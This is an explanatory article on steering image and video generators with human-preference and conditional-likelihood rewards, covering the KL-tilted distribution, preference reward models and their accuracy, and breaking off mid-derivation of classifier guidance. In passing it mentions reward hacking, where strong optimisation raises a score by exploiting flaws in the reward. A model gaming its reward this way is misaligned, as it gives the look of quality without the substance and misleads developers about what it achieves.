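# Human preference rewards and conditional-likelihood rewards for steering image and video generators

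## What a reward does to an image or video generator

Image and video generators turn random noise into pictures or clips, usually in response to a written prompt. Developers train them on large collections of existing images and videos, so their outputs resemble the training data. That resemblance is often not quite what a user wants, so developers steer the trained generator with a reward. A reward is a number r(x,c) that scores a sample x (one image or clip) for a condition c, with higher scores being better. The condition is whatever the sample should match, such as a text prompt, a class label like "cat", a blurred photograph that needs sharpening, or a reference picture.

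A preference reward is a model that has learned to predict which of two samples people pick. A conditional-likelihood reward is log p(c|x), the log-probability of the condition c given the sample x, or roughly how predictable the prompt is to someone who has already seen the sample. Both act on a generator through the same formula, and most of the differences between them appear in how that formula handles their units.

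### From noise to a picture

An image is an array of numbers, one for each colour channel at each pixel. A video has an extra dimension for frames (*Parallel Decoding Distillation for Fast Image and Video Generation*, 2026), but the same mathematics otherwise covers both. The dominant training methods are diffusion and flow matching. Both add noise to clean data and train a neural network to reverse the process.

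Flow matching is the easier of the two to describe. Take a clean training image x and an array of random noise ε of the same size, and mix them in proportions set by a number t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The mixture is the clean image at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and usually the prompt, and is trained to predict ε − x, the direction from image to noise. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives this version and notes that recent image and video models have increasingly adopted it. The network cannot predict this direction exactly, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy mixture. With a squared-error penalty, its best prediction is an average over all of them.

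Generation runs the path backwards. The sampler draws pure noise, evaluates the network, takes a short step against the predicted noise direction, and repeats:

x_next = x_now + (t_next − t_now)·v(x_now, t_now, c)

Here v is the network's prediction. Each step moves the array toward the average of the clean images still compatible with it (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026, *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*). Early on, a huge number of images are compatible, so their average determines little more than the layout. Later, fewer images remain compatible and the average becomes more detailed. McAllister and colleagues used 40 steps in their experiments. *GPD* (2026), which presents a method for faster video generation, reports that high quality usually takes 50 to 100 evaluations of the network.

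Diffusion samplers in the original style differ in that the network estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that these formulations have a common basis, a learned velocity field that transforms noise into data.

The effect of a reward depends on the final output of the generation process. Different random starts give different outputs, so a generator defines a probability distribution p(x) over outputs x, or p(x|c) if it takes a prompt c. The base model is the generator before any steering.

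### What imitation leaves out

A generator that copied its training distribution perfectly would produce good and bad pictures in the same proportions as the data. If a tenth of the training photographs were blurry, a tenth of its pictures would be blurry too. McAllister and colleagues describe pre-training data as large and weakly curated. Developers use it to give the model as much knowledge of the world as possible, with fairly little concern for the quality of the images or their prompts.

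The copy is also imperfect, and one weakness seems to be how well the picture matches the prompt. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), describes images that are technically plausible but don't accurately represent a complex description. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, by Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), also points to a high failure rate in following prompts.

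These two complaints call for different remedies. A perfect p(x|c) would fix the prompt-following but leave dull lighting as common as it is in the data. *Diamond Maps* (2026) notes more generally that in many applications the learned distribution serves only as a prior, which some further requirement then modifies.

The further requirement is hard to write down. McAllister and colleagues describe a "true reward" (more beautiful, better composed, more expressively lit) that nobody can express as a formula, so developers optimise measurable proxies for it. In their example, a reward for legible lettering can leave out the rest of the picture or even make it worse. Pre-training data continually correct every kind of drift, but a reward doesn't correct drift in qualities it doesn't measure, which is why developers tie the steered generator to the base model.

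### The tilted distribution

The usual tether is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Let q be the distribution of the steered generator. Then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

with the sum running over all possible samples (for real images it is an integral). It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q ever produces something that p cannot. The steering problem is to find the q that maximises

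E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ)·KL(q‖p)

where E_q[r(x)] is the average reward of q's samples, for a condition held fixed, and λ is the strength. A large λ makes departures from the base model cheap.

This problem has an exact solution, and the proof, which Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives in full, takes only a few lines. Multiply the objective by λ, which does not change the winner, and collect everything under one sum:

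λE_q[r] − KL(q‖p) = −Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / (p(x)exp(λr(x))) ]

The denominator p(x)exp(λr(x)) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Call its total Z and divide by it, which gives

p_λ(x) = p(x)exp(λr(x)) / Z

Substituting this back in turns the objective into

λE_q[r] − KL(q‖p) = log Z − KL(q‖p_λ)

The term log Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is log Z, and only q = p_λ reaches it. This p_λ is the tilted distribution, which is the base model reweighted to make high-reward samples more likely. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) traces the result to Donsker and Varadhan (1983). The papers use β differently, with Lu writing it for the strength and Lai and colleagues for the inverse of the strength. For a generator that takes a prompt c, the same argument applies to each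 prompt, and the target becomes p(x|c)exp(λr(x,c)), the form in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026).

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. For any two images A and B,

p_λ(A)/p_λ(B) = p(A)/p(B) × exp(λ[r(A) − r(B)])

At λ = 1, a lead of one reward unit multiplies an image's odds against another by about 2.7. The base model's odds still matter a lot. An image that the base model produces a million times less often than another needs a lead of nearly 14 units to become equally likely. An image that the base model never produces still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

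Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because only the difference r(A) − r(B) matters. The constant can vary between prompts, as long as it is the same for all samples of one prompt. Doubling the reward, however, has the same effect as doubling λ, so a reported steering strength of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward.

As λ falls to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base model's, and as λ grows without limit, it concentrates on the highest-reward samples the base model can produce, as *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) notes. Singhal and colleagues point out that if there is a single best sample, the distribution collapses onto it and the generator makes the same picture every time. Between these limits, a larger λ raises the reward but reduces variety. Lu and Lai and colleagues both warn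 that a large λ also invites reward hacking, in which the score rises by exploiting flaws in the reward. Some fine-tuning work omits the KL penalty, which makes the collapsed distribution the formal optimum, though a training run may stop well short of it. In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prefer to speak of "improving" the expected reward rather than "maximizing" it, because they see the reward as a guide for the sampler and seldom the whole goal.

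The tilt describes the distribution of finished samples, but not how to change the denoising steps to produce it. Developers can retrain the network or intervene while it samples. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) observes that, in theory, both methods aim for the same tilted distribution.

### Where the number comes from

The derivation holds for any function r that gives each sample a number and keeps Z finite. Singhal and colleagues list both human preference scores and likelihoods of an attribute as possible rewards.

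To build a preference reward, developers show people pairs of samples and fit scores to their choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one sample is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to every score would fit the choices equally well. It would also leave the tilt unchanged, so this ambiguity is harmless.

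For a conditional-likelihood reward, one needs p(c|x), the probability of the condition given the sample. If c is a class label, a classifier supplies it. If c is a blurred photograph, it follows from a description of the blur and the noise. If c is a text prompt, a vision-language model can supply it, that is, a model that reads images and text together and assigns probabilities to text; the reward is then the prompt likelihood. Bayes' rule relates this quantity to the thing a user actually asks for:

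p(x|c) = p(x)·p(c|x) / p(c)

If the tilt uses the reward r = log p(c|x) with strength λ = 1, then exp(λr) = p(c|x) and the total Z is Σ p(x)p(c|x) = p(c). The tilted distribution is therefore p(x)p(c|x)/p(c), which is p(x|c) by Bayes' rule. Sampling from the base model and keeping each sample x with probability p(c|x) gives the same distribution. At any other strength, the result is proportional to p(x)·p(c|x)^λ, which is generally not the conditional distribution.

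In one case that Karczewski and colleagues work with, the strength λ is the precision of a measurement. Suppose a reference picture c is the image x plus Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood of c given x is then, up to a constant, −½‖x − c‖² divided by the noise variance. So if the reward is −½‖x − c‖², λ is the inverse of the noise variance, and raising it means assuming the reference is less noisy. In their image examples, a reward based on pixel distance pulls samples toward the reference picture as λ rises. When they instead measure distance between CLIP embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise what an image depicts), the samples share the reference's content but stay varied.

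The Bayes identity needs two qualifications. It is exact for whatever p(c|x) one feeds it, so a vision-language model that misjudges images yields an exact answer to a slightly wrong question. The other qualification is easier to overlook. The identity starts from p(x), whereas most people who steer a text-to-image generator start from p(x|c), which already takes the prompt into account. Tilting that by log p(c|x) at strength 1 gives

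p(x|c)·p(c|x) ∝ p(x)·p(c|x)²

and so counts the prompt twice. For a perfect text-to-image model the correct strength would be zero. A positive strength makes up for imperfect prompt-following, or else exaggerates the prompt on purpose, as classifier-free guidance does by amplifying the difference between a generator's predictions with and without the prompt.

### An example with three images

Suppose a base model can produce only three pictures of a dog. Picture A is a handsome portrait with a barely visible hat. Picture B is an ordinary snapshot of a dog in a reddish hat. Picture C is a badly lit photograph of a dog in a plainly red hat. The condition c is the tag "red hat", and the preference scores come from people who mostly care about how attractive a photograph is.

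| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the tag given the image | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Tilt by log-likelihood, λ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tilt by log-likelihood, λ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Preference score | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tilt by preference score, λ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

For the likelihood at λ = 1, multiplying the first two rows gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.18, which are then divided by their sum, 0.41. That sum is p(c), the chance that the tag fits a picture drawn from the base model. The tag fits C better than B, but B is more common in the base model by the same factor, so conditioning makes them equally likely rather than selecting the best match.

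The same example shows the effect of the KL penalty. At λ = 1, the unsteered model has an average reward of −1.33 and no penalty, so its objective is −1.33. A generator that always returned C would raise the average reward to −0.11 but have a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −1.71, which is worse than the unsteered model's. The tilted distribution has an average reward of −0.55 and a penalty of 0.34. Its total of −0.89 equals the maximum from the derivation, the logarithm of 0.41.

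At λ = 2 the tag's probabilities are squared, and C becomes the most probable. This row gives the distribution conditional on two independent labellers both applying the tag. The same distribution results from taking a perfect conditional generator, which already produces 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44, and tilting it again by the same likelihood at strength 1.

Real prompt likelihoods are far smaller than 0.1 or 0.9, since an enormous number of captions could describe any one picture. But probabilities in the ratio 1 to 6 to 9 give the same tilt however small they are, because a common factor in p(c|x) only adds a constant to its logarithm. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of words in the prompt, however, rescales the reward, so λ = 1 no longer has its Bayesian meaning.

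The preference tilt gives most of the probability to A, the picture that fits the tag worst. Part of the contrast arises because the two rewards rank the pictures in opposite orders, which no choice of strength would change. The rest depends on the strength, λ. At λ = 1/2 the preference tilt gives the three pictures probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and at λ = 2 it gives them 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The scores have a unit, since under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 1 means that people choose the better picture about 73% of the time. But that win rate is no reason to multiply a picture's odds of appearing by 2.7, as λ = 1 does, rather than by 1.6 or 7.4.

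The experimenter has to choose the strength of a preference reward, even if the preference score is treated as a likelihood. Subtracting the top score turns the three scores into 0, −1 and −2, and their exponentials (1, 0.37 and 0.14) can be read as the chances that some judge accepts each picture. Tilting at λ = 1 is then conditioning on acceptance. But tilting at λ = 2 also conditions on acceptance, by a stricter judge whose chances are 1, 0.14 and 0.02, and the recorded choices between pairs give no reason to favour either judge. Annotators can check, at least in principle, whether "red hat" fits pictures like B six times in ten, but there is no comparable check for the judge's chances.

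## Rewards learned from human comparisons

The dog example assumed a set of preference scores. Developers have to estimate real scores from people's choices. Most gather prompts, generate several images for each, ask people which image they prefer, discard unreliable votes, and train a network to predict the remaining votes. Decisions at each step affect what the reward measures.

### Collecting the votes

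For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues selected 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts typed by real users, using a similarity measure to keep the selection diverse. Each prompt came with four to nine existing images. Annotators from a professional data company first sorted the prompts and flagged problematic ones. They then rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, before ranking the images from best to worst. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. After two months, 8,878 prompts remained. A ranking of k images contains up to k(k−1)/2 pairwise choices, so nine images can supply 36. In total, the rankings produced 136,892 pairs.

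Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected preferences from the people who wrote the prompts. In their web application, a user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The team had also tried four images at once and a version without ties, but two images with ties kept users more engaged and gave better agreement between raters. They banned users who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the application at once.

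Unlike hired annotators, volunteers know what they had in mind when they wrote the prompt, but their prompts are often repetitive. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that prompts recurring more than 50 times account for about 35% of the Pick-a-Pic records, though they make up less than 5% of the distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues give records with more frequent prompts less weight, which should reduce the effect of this repetition. Prompts in DiffusionDB often contain terms whose effect depends on the generator's training data. About 15% name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain the word "artstation". Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences before 57 contractors judged the images.

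How strictly researchers filter the votes affects the scale of the reward. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) filtered very strictly. To qualify, annotators had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly, on a set labelled by 20 professional artists. Between 9 and 19 people then voted on each pair, and the team trained only on pairs where their confidence in the result exceeded 95%, plus choices that users of the image service Midjourney had made themselves. They also added real photographs to the comparisons, because earlier datasets had no high-quality photographs to mark the top of the quality range.

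### Fitting scores to the votes

Let x_w be the image a voter chose and x_l the one they passed over. The Bradley–Terry model gives that choice the probability

P(x_w beats x_l | c) = σ(r(x_w,c) − r(x_l,c)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training makes the recorded votes as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all votes of

L = −log σ(r(x_w,c) − r(x_l,c))

Suppose one image scores 0.7 higher than another. Since σ(0.7) is about 0.67, the model predicts that people choose the higher-scoring image 67% of the time. The loss on a vote is −log 0.67, or 0.40, if the voter chooses that image, and −log 0.33, or 1.10, if the voter chooses the other. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each vote changes the gap between the scores. A vote for the higher-scoring image widens the gap with a strength of 0.33, and a vote for the other narrows it with a strength of 0.67.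 When 67 voters in 100 choose the higher-scoring image, these effects cancel (67 × 0.33 = 33 × 0.67) and the gap stays at 0.7. Kirstain and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

Few image pairs get 100 votes. In the training data for HPSv2, Wu and colleagues' reward model, a single annotator ranked each group of four images. The network therefore has to pool evidence from similar images and prompts, so its score for any one image is a prediction about images like it.

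### What the votes leave undetermined

Every vote compares two images for the same prompt, so the constant that drops out of both the fit and the tilt can be a different g(c) for each prompt. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) find such a term in their derivation in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* and note that it cancels from each comparison.

The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Ma and colleagues report that images from the generator FLUX.1-dev average 11.70 on prompts about characters and 9.39 on prompts about design. The generator may draw characters better, or HPSv3 may just give higher scores to pictures of characters. Ten of the eleven generators they tested score lower on design, but votes between images for the same prompt can't show which explanation is right. Two generators can still be compared on the same prompts,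 because the constants cancel. A rule like "discard anything below 9", however, could be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. A trained network probably doesn't produce wildly arbitrary constants, since similar prompts tend to get similar scores, but nothing in the loss makes them correct.

Pairs that consist of one image and two prompts, only one of which describes the image, do constrain the per-prompt constants g(c). The reward gap in such a pair includes g(c), so training on it ties the constants of different prompts together. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) add these pairs in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*. They wanted to restore visual understanding that VLMs, including HPSv3's base model, lose during preference training, and the constraint on g(c) was a side effect.

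The votes fix the scale of the scores, but a gap between two scores measures how consistently people choose one image over the other, not how much better it is. The gap is huge if everyone notices the same trivial flaw, and zero if people split evenly over a drastic difference in style. Careless voting shrinks the scale. If 90% of attentive voters prefer image A, the gap is 2.2, but if half of all votes are random clicks, the recorded share drops to 70% and the gap to 0.85. Tilting with the same strength λ then has a much weaker effect, even though the images have not changed.

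Filtering has the opposite effect. A pair on which 95% of voters agree has a score gap of about 2.9. If all voters agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the network's limits and the training time restrict the gap. This may be part of why HPSv3's scores spread so widely. Its average scores range from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for the generator Kolors. Taken literally, a gap of that size means that fewer than one person in 10,000 would choose the older model's image. That figure describes pairs that survived the filter, and ordinary viewers would surely agree less often.

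### When preferences do not fit the model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds of A beating B, multiplied by the odds of B beating C, equal the odds of A beating C. People's preferences may not satisfy this. Suppose three pictures are generated for one prompt, where A is a watercolour, B is a photograph, and C is the same photograph slightly out of focus. Sixty per cent of people prefer watercolours, so 60% choose A over B and 60% choose A over C, while 90% choose B over C. The model implies that A beats C with odds of 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, a win rate of 93%. The actual rate is 60%, so no three scores reproduce all three results, and the fitted scores can only approximate them.

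The compromise depends on how often voters saw each pair. If they only saw A against B, the fitted gap is 0.41 in favour of A. If they saw all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts B ahead of A by about 0.15, even though most people prefer A to B, because B's heavy wins over C pull its score up. More generally, if the generator that supplied the pictures produces A and B equally often, the same tastes give A the higher score when C makes up less than a quarter of the pictures, and B the higher score when C makes up more.

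*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that even with unlimited votes, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of samples that people compared. This dependence disappears if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons connect all the samples. The paper studies language models, but its argument does not depend on the samples being text.

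This is a problem for steering, which changes what the generator produces. Once steering has made the blurry photographs rare, a reward that puts B first because of them no longer matches the votes people would cast on the new output. Developers can collect fresh votes on the steered generator's samples, at a cost. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the scores with a model that takes two samples and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. Its target for each pair is the share of votes for the first sample, regardless of what else people saw. Steering then aims for a Nash equilibrium, a generator whose samples win at least half the time against those of any other generator. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to image diffusion models and trains on Pick-a-Pic.

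A pairwise model supplies no r(x,c), so the tilt p(x|c)exp(λr(x,c)) cannot be computed. Selection also takes more work, since ranking n images can require n(n−1)/2 comparisons instead of n scores. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes an intermediate approach. One version of its reward assigns each image a vector. In two dimensions, the predicted preference between two images depends on the signed area of the parallelogram their vectors span. Three vectors at 120 degrees to each other can therefore represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible with one scalar score per image. The team reports better predictions from this version and keeps a scalar version for uses that need a single number.

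### From ImageReward to HPSv3

ImageReward starts from BLIP, a pretrained model that processes a caption while attending to the image. A small network turns the combined features into a score. Xu and colleagues found that the model overfitted quickly and did best when they froze 70% of BLIP's layers. ImageReward agreed with the human choice on 65.1% of held-out pairs. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts raised agreement by only two percentage points.

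PickScore, from Kirstain and colleagues, uses a larger pool of votes and a simpler scorer. Its network is CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, which turns the prompt and the image into one vector each. The score is the inner product of the two vectors times a learned factor. Training on 583,747 votes took less than an hour on eight GPUs. HPSv2 has almost the same design, with a similarly large CLIP. Its dataset contains 798,090 choices, of which 645,090 were for training. The images came from nine generators of several types plus real photographs, whereas the earlier datasets relied mainly on Stable Diffusion, a popular open generator, and its variants.

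HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters, and uses 1.17 million comparisons. It also changes the loss by having the network output a mean score and a spread for each image. The predicted win rate is the average of σ(r_1 − r_2) over random draws of the two scores. If the means are 2 apart, the prediction is 88% when the spreads are tiny, but roughly 73% when each score has a standard deviation of 2. The network can therefore predict a win rate closer to 50% for a hard pair without moving the means together.

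The table gives percentage accuracy on the test sets of the four datasets. HPSv2 was trained on HPDv2, and HPSv3 on HPDv3. The last two rows come from *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from Ma and colleagues.

| Reward | Human choices | Backbone | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | none | CLIP-H | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
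| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 | CLIP-H | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,000 | CLIP-H | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DyCoRM (2026) | 23,000 pairs, several judgments each | InternVL-3-8B | 67.2 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5, no preference training | none | GPT-5 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 67.5 | 65.8 |

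The three rewards from 2023 do well on their own datasets' test sets and less well on others. PickScore leads ImageReward by nine points on Pick-a-Pic's test set but trails it by more than three on ImageReward's. Each reward seems to have learned patterns specific to its dataset's prompts, voters and generators, as well as tastes that people share. HPSv3 beats all three on every test set.

Most of HPSv3's improvement comes from the larger network. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP under the same conditions, it reached 63.5% on HPDv3, no better than the older rewards. A two-billion-parameter version of the VLM reached only 66.3%, while the seven-billion-parameter version reached 76.3% with the ordinary loss. Modelling the spread added another 0.6 points on HPDv3 and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

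### Scorers built on larger models

Since HPSv3, most new scorers have started from a VLM, and they differ mainly in how they get a score from it. The most common method is still to attach a small output layer and train it with the Bradley–Terry loss. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with a 27-billion-parameter model and about five million votes from an online leaderboard. *DiT-Reward* (2026) builds its scorer on the image generator's internal representations instead of a VLM.

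Generative reward models keep the VLM's ability to write and have it give its judgment in words, in the hope that it reasons better in the format it was trained on. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists RewardDance and UnifiedReward as examples. Su and colleagues tested a compromise in which the score is the probability that the VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether this is a good image of the prompt. Without preference training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.6% on the ImageReward test set this way. In a separate experiment, they trained a smaller VLM's "Yes" probability on human votes. The model kept most of its visual understanding but predicted votes two points less accurately than the same VLM with an output layer.

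They attribute this to the tighter constraint on what training could change. The limited range of the scores may also contribute. Each score is a probability, so two images' scores can differ by at most 1, and the training loss cannot predict a win rate above σ(1), or about 73%, even for pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

General-purpose models without preference training predict human preferences less accurately than one might expect. In tests by Qian and colleagues, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 only matched plain CLIP on Pick-a-Pic and scored more than nine points below HPSv3 on ImageReward's test set. Newer models may do better, but recognizing what an image shows is evidently not enough to predict which of two images people will like.

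### What 65% accuracy means

An accuracy of 65%, where random guessing would get 50%, is close to the rate at which people agree with each other. In *ImageReward*, two annotators who judged the same pair agreed 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time.

The 65.3% agreement rate limits how often any scorer can match a random voter. Even a scorer that always picked the more popular image would match only 65.3% to 78% of the time, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. The upper limit applies if the same share p of people prefers the more popular image on every pair. Two random people then agree with probability p² + (1−p)², and setting this to 0.653 gives p = 0.78. The lower limit applies if everyone agrees on 31% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest, since the scorer would then match every voter on the first group but only half of them on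 the second.

The later results point to the lower part of that range. From ImageReward to HPSv3, accuracy rose by 18 points on HPDv3 but by less than two on ImageReward's test set, probably because noise in the votes limits further gains there. The human figures are rough. They come from 778 pairs, and the test set favours annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers, which should somewhat raise the highest accuracy a model can reach on it.

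How often people agree depends heavily on which images they compare. In the HPSv2 data, annotators agreed 93% of the time when they compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but only 62% of the time when they compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2. This explains how HPSv2 can score 83.3% on one test set and 65.7% on another. Steering relies on the harder kind of comparison, because it chooses among samples that one generator made for one prompt, and these tend to be close in quality.

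Pick-a-Pic's accuracies need a separate correction because a scorer gets half a point when either it or the user declares a tie and the other doesn't. Declaring a tie every time therefore earns at least 50%. Random scores reach 56.8%, so PickScore's 70.5% is less impressive than it looks next to ImageReward's 65.1%. Kirstain and colleagues call the result superhuman because their expert annotators got 68.0%. Those annotators were friends and colleagues who, as the paper stresses, didn't know what the user had wanted, so the result shows that PickScore predicted users' choices better than outsiders did.

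A scorer that gets a third of close pairs wrong can still be useful. When Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to pick the best images from sets of 9 to 64, human judges preferred its picks to random ones 77% of the time. PickScore's picks beat the generator's ordinary output in 71% of comparisons. If the errors are independent, they also average out over many images. For example, ImageReward ranked six generators in the same order as human judges did. Strong optimisation exploits systematic errors, which do not average out.

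### What one score averages away

In the watercolour example, the direct vote between A and B gives the watercolour a lead of 0.41. A reward with that lead steers in the wrong direction, at every positive strength, for the 40% of people who prefer photographs. Better data wouldn't help them, because the score already summarises a divided population correctly.

Munos and colleagues give a sharper example with three outputs and three groups of people. Across the whole population, each output beats one rival and loses to the other by about two to one, so the fitted scores are almost equal. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, one output gets a tiny lead, and a generator that only maximises the reward will produce nothing else. If that group is slightly larger instead, the generator switches entirely to a different output. Their Nash solution keeps all three outputs in nearly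 equal shares. The example is a good argument against maximising a reward without a KL penalty, but a weaker one against the tilted distribution, which gives outputs with nearly equal scores nearly equal odds unless λ is very large.

A single vote also combines judgments of different qualities. Jang and colleagues write the overall reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ w_i r_i, with a term for each quality, such as attractiveness or prompt match. Suppose one image scores 2 points higher than another on attractiveness and 1 point lower on prompt match, and both weights are 1. Its total reward is 1 point higher, and people choose it 73% of the time. Even a scorer that learns the sum perfectly can give an attractive image that ignores the prompt the same score as a plain image that follows it. Kirstain and colleagues saw signs of this in PickScore, which often ranked more attractive images higher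 than plain CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of prompt match.

The weights reflect the annotators' instructions as well as their own preferences. Annotators for both ImageReward and HPSv2 received instructions on how to balance prompt match against image quality when the two conflict, so different instructions could have produced a different reward.

### Separate qualities and stated criteria

One approach is to score each quality separately. Zhou and colleagues gave a 4.2-billion-parameter vision-language model separate small sets of add-on weights for prompt match, visual flaws and safety. On MJ-Bench, a benchmark for image judges, their safety scorer was right on 92% of pairs when ties didn't count, against 42% for PickScore and 39% for ImageReward. Training on votes about overall appeal apparently does little to help a scorer judge safety. The gain in prompt match is less clear. With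 ties counted, their scorer got 66% and PickScore 59%, but with ties excluded, a later version of HPSv2 got 70% and theirs 66%.

Jang and colleagues apply the same idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator directly on the pairs, with no separate reward. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of the whole winning image, including the qualities on which it was worse. In their variant, the generator also receives a label for each quality, showing whether the image won, lost or tied. During generation, a user can then ask for a win on chosen qualities. The method outperformed the team's baselines with 18% of the training data on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3% on the larger SDXL. It did well even when they trained it only on pairs with conflicting qualities, while ordinary DPO on those pairs made the generator worse. However, the paper defines each label as the sign of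 the difference between the two images' rewards for that quality, so the method needs those rewards first.

A fixed list of qualities may still miss what a user cares about. A poster needs readable text, while an illustration for a story needs the right expression on a face. Qian and colleagues therefore had annotators write the criteria. For each prompt and pair of images, one person proposed five criteria, and others edited the list until three people in a row made no changes. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion and overall. The resulting dataset has 23,378 pairs and 94,572 criteria. Their model, DyCoRM, learns first to write such criteria and then to compare two images on a given one. In their tests, comparing the images directly worked better than scoring each one separately.

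On its own benchmark, DyCoRM matched human judgments on a single criterion 69.7% of the time, against 58.8% for GPT-5 and 51.1% for HPSv3. The gap to HPSv3 is partly due to format, because HPSv3 could only receive the criterion as part of the prompt, an input it had never trained on. For overall preference, the lead on the same benchmark shrinks to six points (79.1% against 73.2%), and on the four outside test sets it nearly vanishes, as the table shows. This is roughly the result one would hope for, since stating a criterion helps when the user has one and does no harm when the question is which image people like better overall.

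### Rewards for one person

Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, argue that people can show their taste in colour, light or composition more easily by choosing between images than by stating criteria. In their method, a VLM turns a few of a user's past choices into a numerical summary of that user's taste, which the generator takes as input alongside the prompt. They then fine-tune the generator on votes from many Pick-a-Pic users, pairing each vote with the summary of the person who cast it. After that, a new user needs to supply only a handful of choices, and the generator needs no further training.

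With four choices per new user, the images beat those of Stable Cascade, the base generator, 76% of the time on average. But GPT-4o judged the images in place of the users, so the win rate reflects one model's assessment of how well the images fit the examples. The fine-tuning also shifted the generator toward what Pick-a-Pic users like in general, which would raise the win rate even if the personal summaries had no effect.

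Predicting a user's own later choices is a more direct test. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) sets up this test with the 631 Pick-a-Pic users who had cast the most votes, holding back 50 pairs from each and fitting a personal reward to the rest. Fifty pairs are too few to measure accuracy precisely for one person. At an accuracy of 65%, chance alone moves the result by about seven points in either direction. The 31,550 held-back pairs from all the users together are enough to detect a small average gain. Typical users provide even less data. Pick-a-Pic's training set averages about 133 votes per person, and most people who use an image generator will never cast that many, so a personal reward has to rely mostly on other people's votes.

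## Rewards defined as the log-likelihood of a condition

Unlike a preference reward, a conditional-likelihood reward, r(x,c) = log p(c|x), has a natural strength, λ = 1, as long as p(c|x) is correct and the base model has not already taken the condition into account. How reliable this strength is depends on the source of p(c|x), which can range from the known blur of a lens to a similarity score merely treated as a log-probability.

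### A classifier's label probability

When the condition is a class label, a classifier trained on labelled images outputs p(c|x) directly. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used such a classifier to steer a diffusion model. Their method, classifier guidance, changes each denoising step. Strümke and Langseth (2023) derive this change in *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models*.

An unguided step draws a slightly cleaner image x_next from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance b. Suppose the current, noisier image carries no information about the label that x_next lacks. Bayes' rule then gives

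p(x_next | x_now, c) ∝ p(x_next | x_now) · p(c | x_next)

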